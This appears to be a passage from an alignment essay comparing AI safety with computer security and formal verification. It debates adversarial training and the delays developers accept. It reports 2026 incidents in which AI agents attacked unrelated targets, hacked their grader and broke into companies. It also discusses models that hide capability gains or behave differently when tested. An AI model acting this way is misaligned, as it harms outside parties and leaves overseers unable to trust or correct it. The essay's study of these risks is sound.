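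AI companies would also bear only part of the loss from a serious failure. Amodei worries that a swarm of AI agents could take over computers across the internet, most of them owned by other people, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A rule could correct this, but governments have shown little interest in the strongest version. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, President Trump refused and Beijing dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and would limit how fast AI systems may improve their successors. Nuclear regulators could demand evidence about compilers because suppliers had ways to produce it,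 but even a willing government could not require a robust alignment method today, because none exists.

Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling this delay very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is evidence that a developer will accept some delay. The same figures suggest a limit, because a method that added a year would erase a company's whole lead.

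### Whether training has an adversary

Even if alignment fails several of these conditions, it may not need what computer security needs. Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about this.

Yudkowsky's main example is a file of passwords. A careful programmer might encrypt the file, hide the key, and then encrypt and hide that key too. An attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly gets past all of these barriers at once. A better design stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The computer can still check a login, but a thief who copies the file can't log in with it, so security doesn't depend on the assumption that nobody can read the file. Yudkowsky thinks AI needs such designs because even rare flaws are likely to be found when something searches for them, whether or not there is an enemy.

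Pope replies that security is unusual because it involves attackers, and that a security mindset would be a terrible approach to raising children, for example. A defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. A training method that produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time doesn't get worse with use, because no adversary in the training process is looking for ways to make it fail. Pope regards such a method as very close to a full solution. He allows two exceptions, because users deliberately attack models and a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary.

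Whether a 99 percent success rate is enough depends on the consequences of failure. If developers train 20 powerful models with this method, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one model is misaligned is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. That might be acceptable if people can switch the model off and try again, but not if the first failure is permanent.

Others argue that training can be adversarial without an enemy. *Where does adversarial pressure come from* considers a system that generates plans and an evaluator that scores them. If the evaluator has any weakness, a strong enough search will find a bad plan that scores well. For example, suppose a search covers a million plans, and the evaluator judges them all correctly except for ten harmful ones, to which it gives the highest scores. The evaluator is right about 99.999 percent of the plans, but the search picks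 a harmful one every time.

This example assumes that the search covers a huge range of plans and keeps only the top one. Training is somewhat different, since models start by imitating human writing and developers adjust them gradually. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* still holds that one can model the training of a superintelligent system as adversarial. How well this description fits depends on how hard developers push for high scores.

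In 2023 Pope wrote that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring them. This is close to what the evaluator argument predicts, and it counts against applying Pope's description of ChatGPT to later agents. It doesn't refute his point about the mathematics of training, because the adversary was the trained model. Pope and Yudkowsky both want to avoid creating hostile systems in the first place, and Pope thinks this is fairly easy. Arbital takes the opposite view, that configuring a smarter-than-human AI so that it doesn't become an adversary puts much the same strain on designers as facing an intelligent attacker.

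### Failures that people can survive and study

Patching is enough when people can undo the damage, and Yudkowsky himself accepts it for software that destroys nothing important when it fails. In a comment on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a former fraud-prevention consultant similarly argued that companies lose a small and fairly predictable sum to fraud each year, so they buy some precautions and skip the elaborate ones that security experts would like.

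Failures also taught programmers how to build robust methods. *Security Mindset* describes its author's yearly tests of one organisation, which always found the same flaw that let outsiders insert their own code into its web pages. The organisation's programmers kept filtering out the latest attack instead of making browsers treat such input as plain text. People in the software industry needed many examples before they understood the right fix. The author eventually found ways to prevent developers from introducing about 80 percent of web vulnerabilities, but expects alignment researchers to get far fewer examples, because the first real failure may kill everyone.

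Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but he thinks they can learn from failures before then. He worries that nothing will force companies to act on what they learn, since a company whose product works well enough can carry on without solving the problem.

Each side can find support in the incidents of 2026, which did little damage and gave researchers real examples of misaligned behaviour in capable systems. Several companies changed their plans in response. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critique of Amodei, concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but calls Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for the superintelligence the company is racing to build.

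But people can learn only from failures they notice. Google's model broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after a newspaper asked. Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. In late September AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, and the researchers who investigated could not confidently say whose they were. These delays were harmless because the agents weren't capable enough to do lasting damage. A more capable system could do irreversible harm in the same months.

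Lessons from weak systems also have to apply to strong ones. A patch for a known software bug works regardless of who next tries to exploit the bug. But training that stops today's agents from attacking their grader might teach a later model to behave well, or only to avoid attacks that people detect. Christiano argues that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, which is a reason to investigate failures in current models closely even after a fix appears to work.

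### Fifteen years and an extra year or two

seL4's developers finished their proof in 2009, and the first mass-produced car with the kernel went on sale in 2024. CompCert took 18 years to get from its first release to an airliner. In September 2026 Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's could be able to take over the entire internet.

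The 15 years overstate the delay that alignment would face. In those years, after the proof was finished, seL4's developers built the missing parts around the kernel and waited for customers. An AI company is the first user of its own models and could apply a new training method to its next model within months. The time spent on research is a better comparison, but it is less encouraging. The Air Force's panel asked in 1972 for a kernel that people could analyse completely, and seL4's proof came 37 years later.

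AI could speed up alignment research, but fitting 15 years of work into two would require researchers to work seven and a half times as fast. Christiano expected that by the time AI systems could double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly accelerate alignment research. But faster AI research also brings dangerous systems closer. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, alignment researchers will get the same amount of work done before dangerous systems arrive, because they will have half as much time.

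The delays companies have adopted are much shorter than a year. Besides the six weeks, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it for research on more capable successors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost too inadequate for words and compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

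Judging by the cases in the table, a year or two is enough time to extend a robust method that already works, but not to invent one. Developers could use that time to put verified barriers around models or to study current failures more closely. Proving something about the values of a large network in that time would require a much faster breakthrough than any in the history of software verification.

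### Robustness without a proof

Robust alignment may not take the form of a proof. Storing passwords as hashes protects them however an attacker reads the file, including in ways nobody has thought of, and programmers adopted it without formally verifying their login systems. The reference entry *Security Mindset* says that a strong argument for a system's security needs few assumptions, near-certainty about each one, and a conclusion that gives people a meaningful guarantee. A formal proof can connect the assumptions to the conclusion, but a good design can make the connection short enough for people to check without one.

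When a colleague doubted that an AI system could become much more capable overnight while nobody was watching, Yudkowsky answered that the design shouldn't depend on anyone guessing this correctly. The system should measure its own improvement and stop at a fixed limit until a person has checked it. It would then be safe however fast it improved, provided that the measurement and the stop worked. Developers could build this without specifying human values, and ordinary formal verification might cover the code that stops the system.

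The measurement is harder to secure, because a capable model might hide how much it has improved. Yudkowsky advises people to write down the argument for a system's safety, check that it includes every factual assumption, and then ask whether they believe each one. For today's leading models, the argument often includes the assumption that a model will behave in use as it did in testing. A deceptive model would make that assumption false, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the deception.
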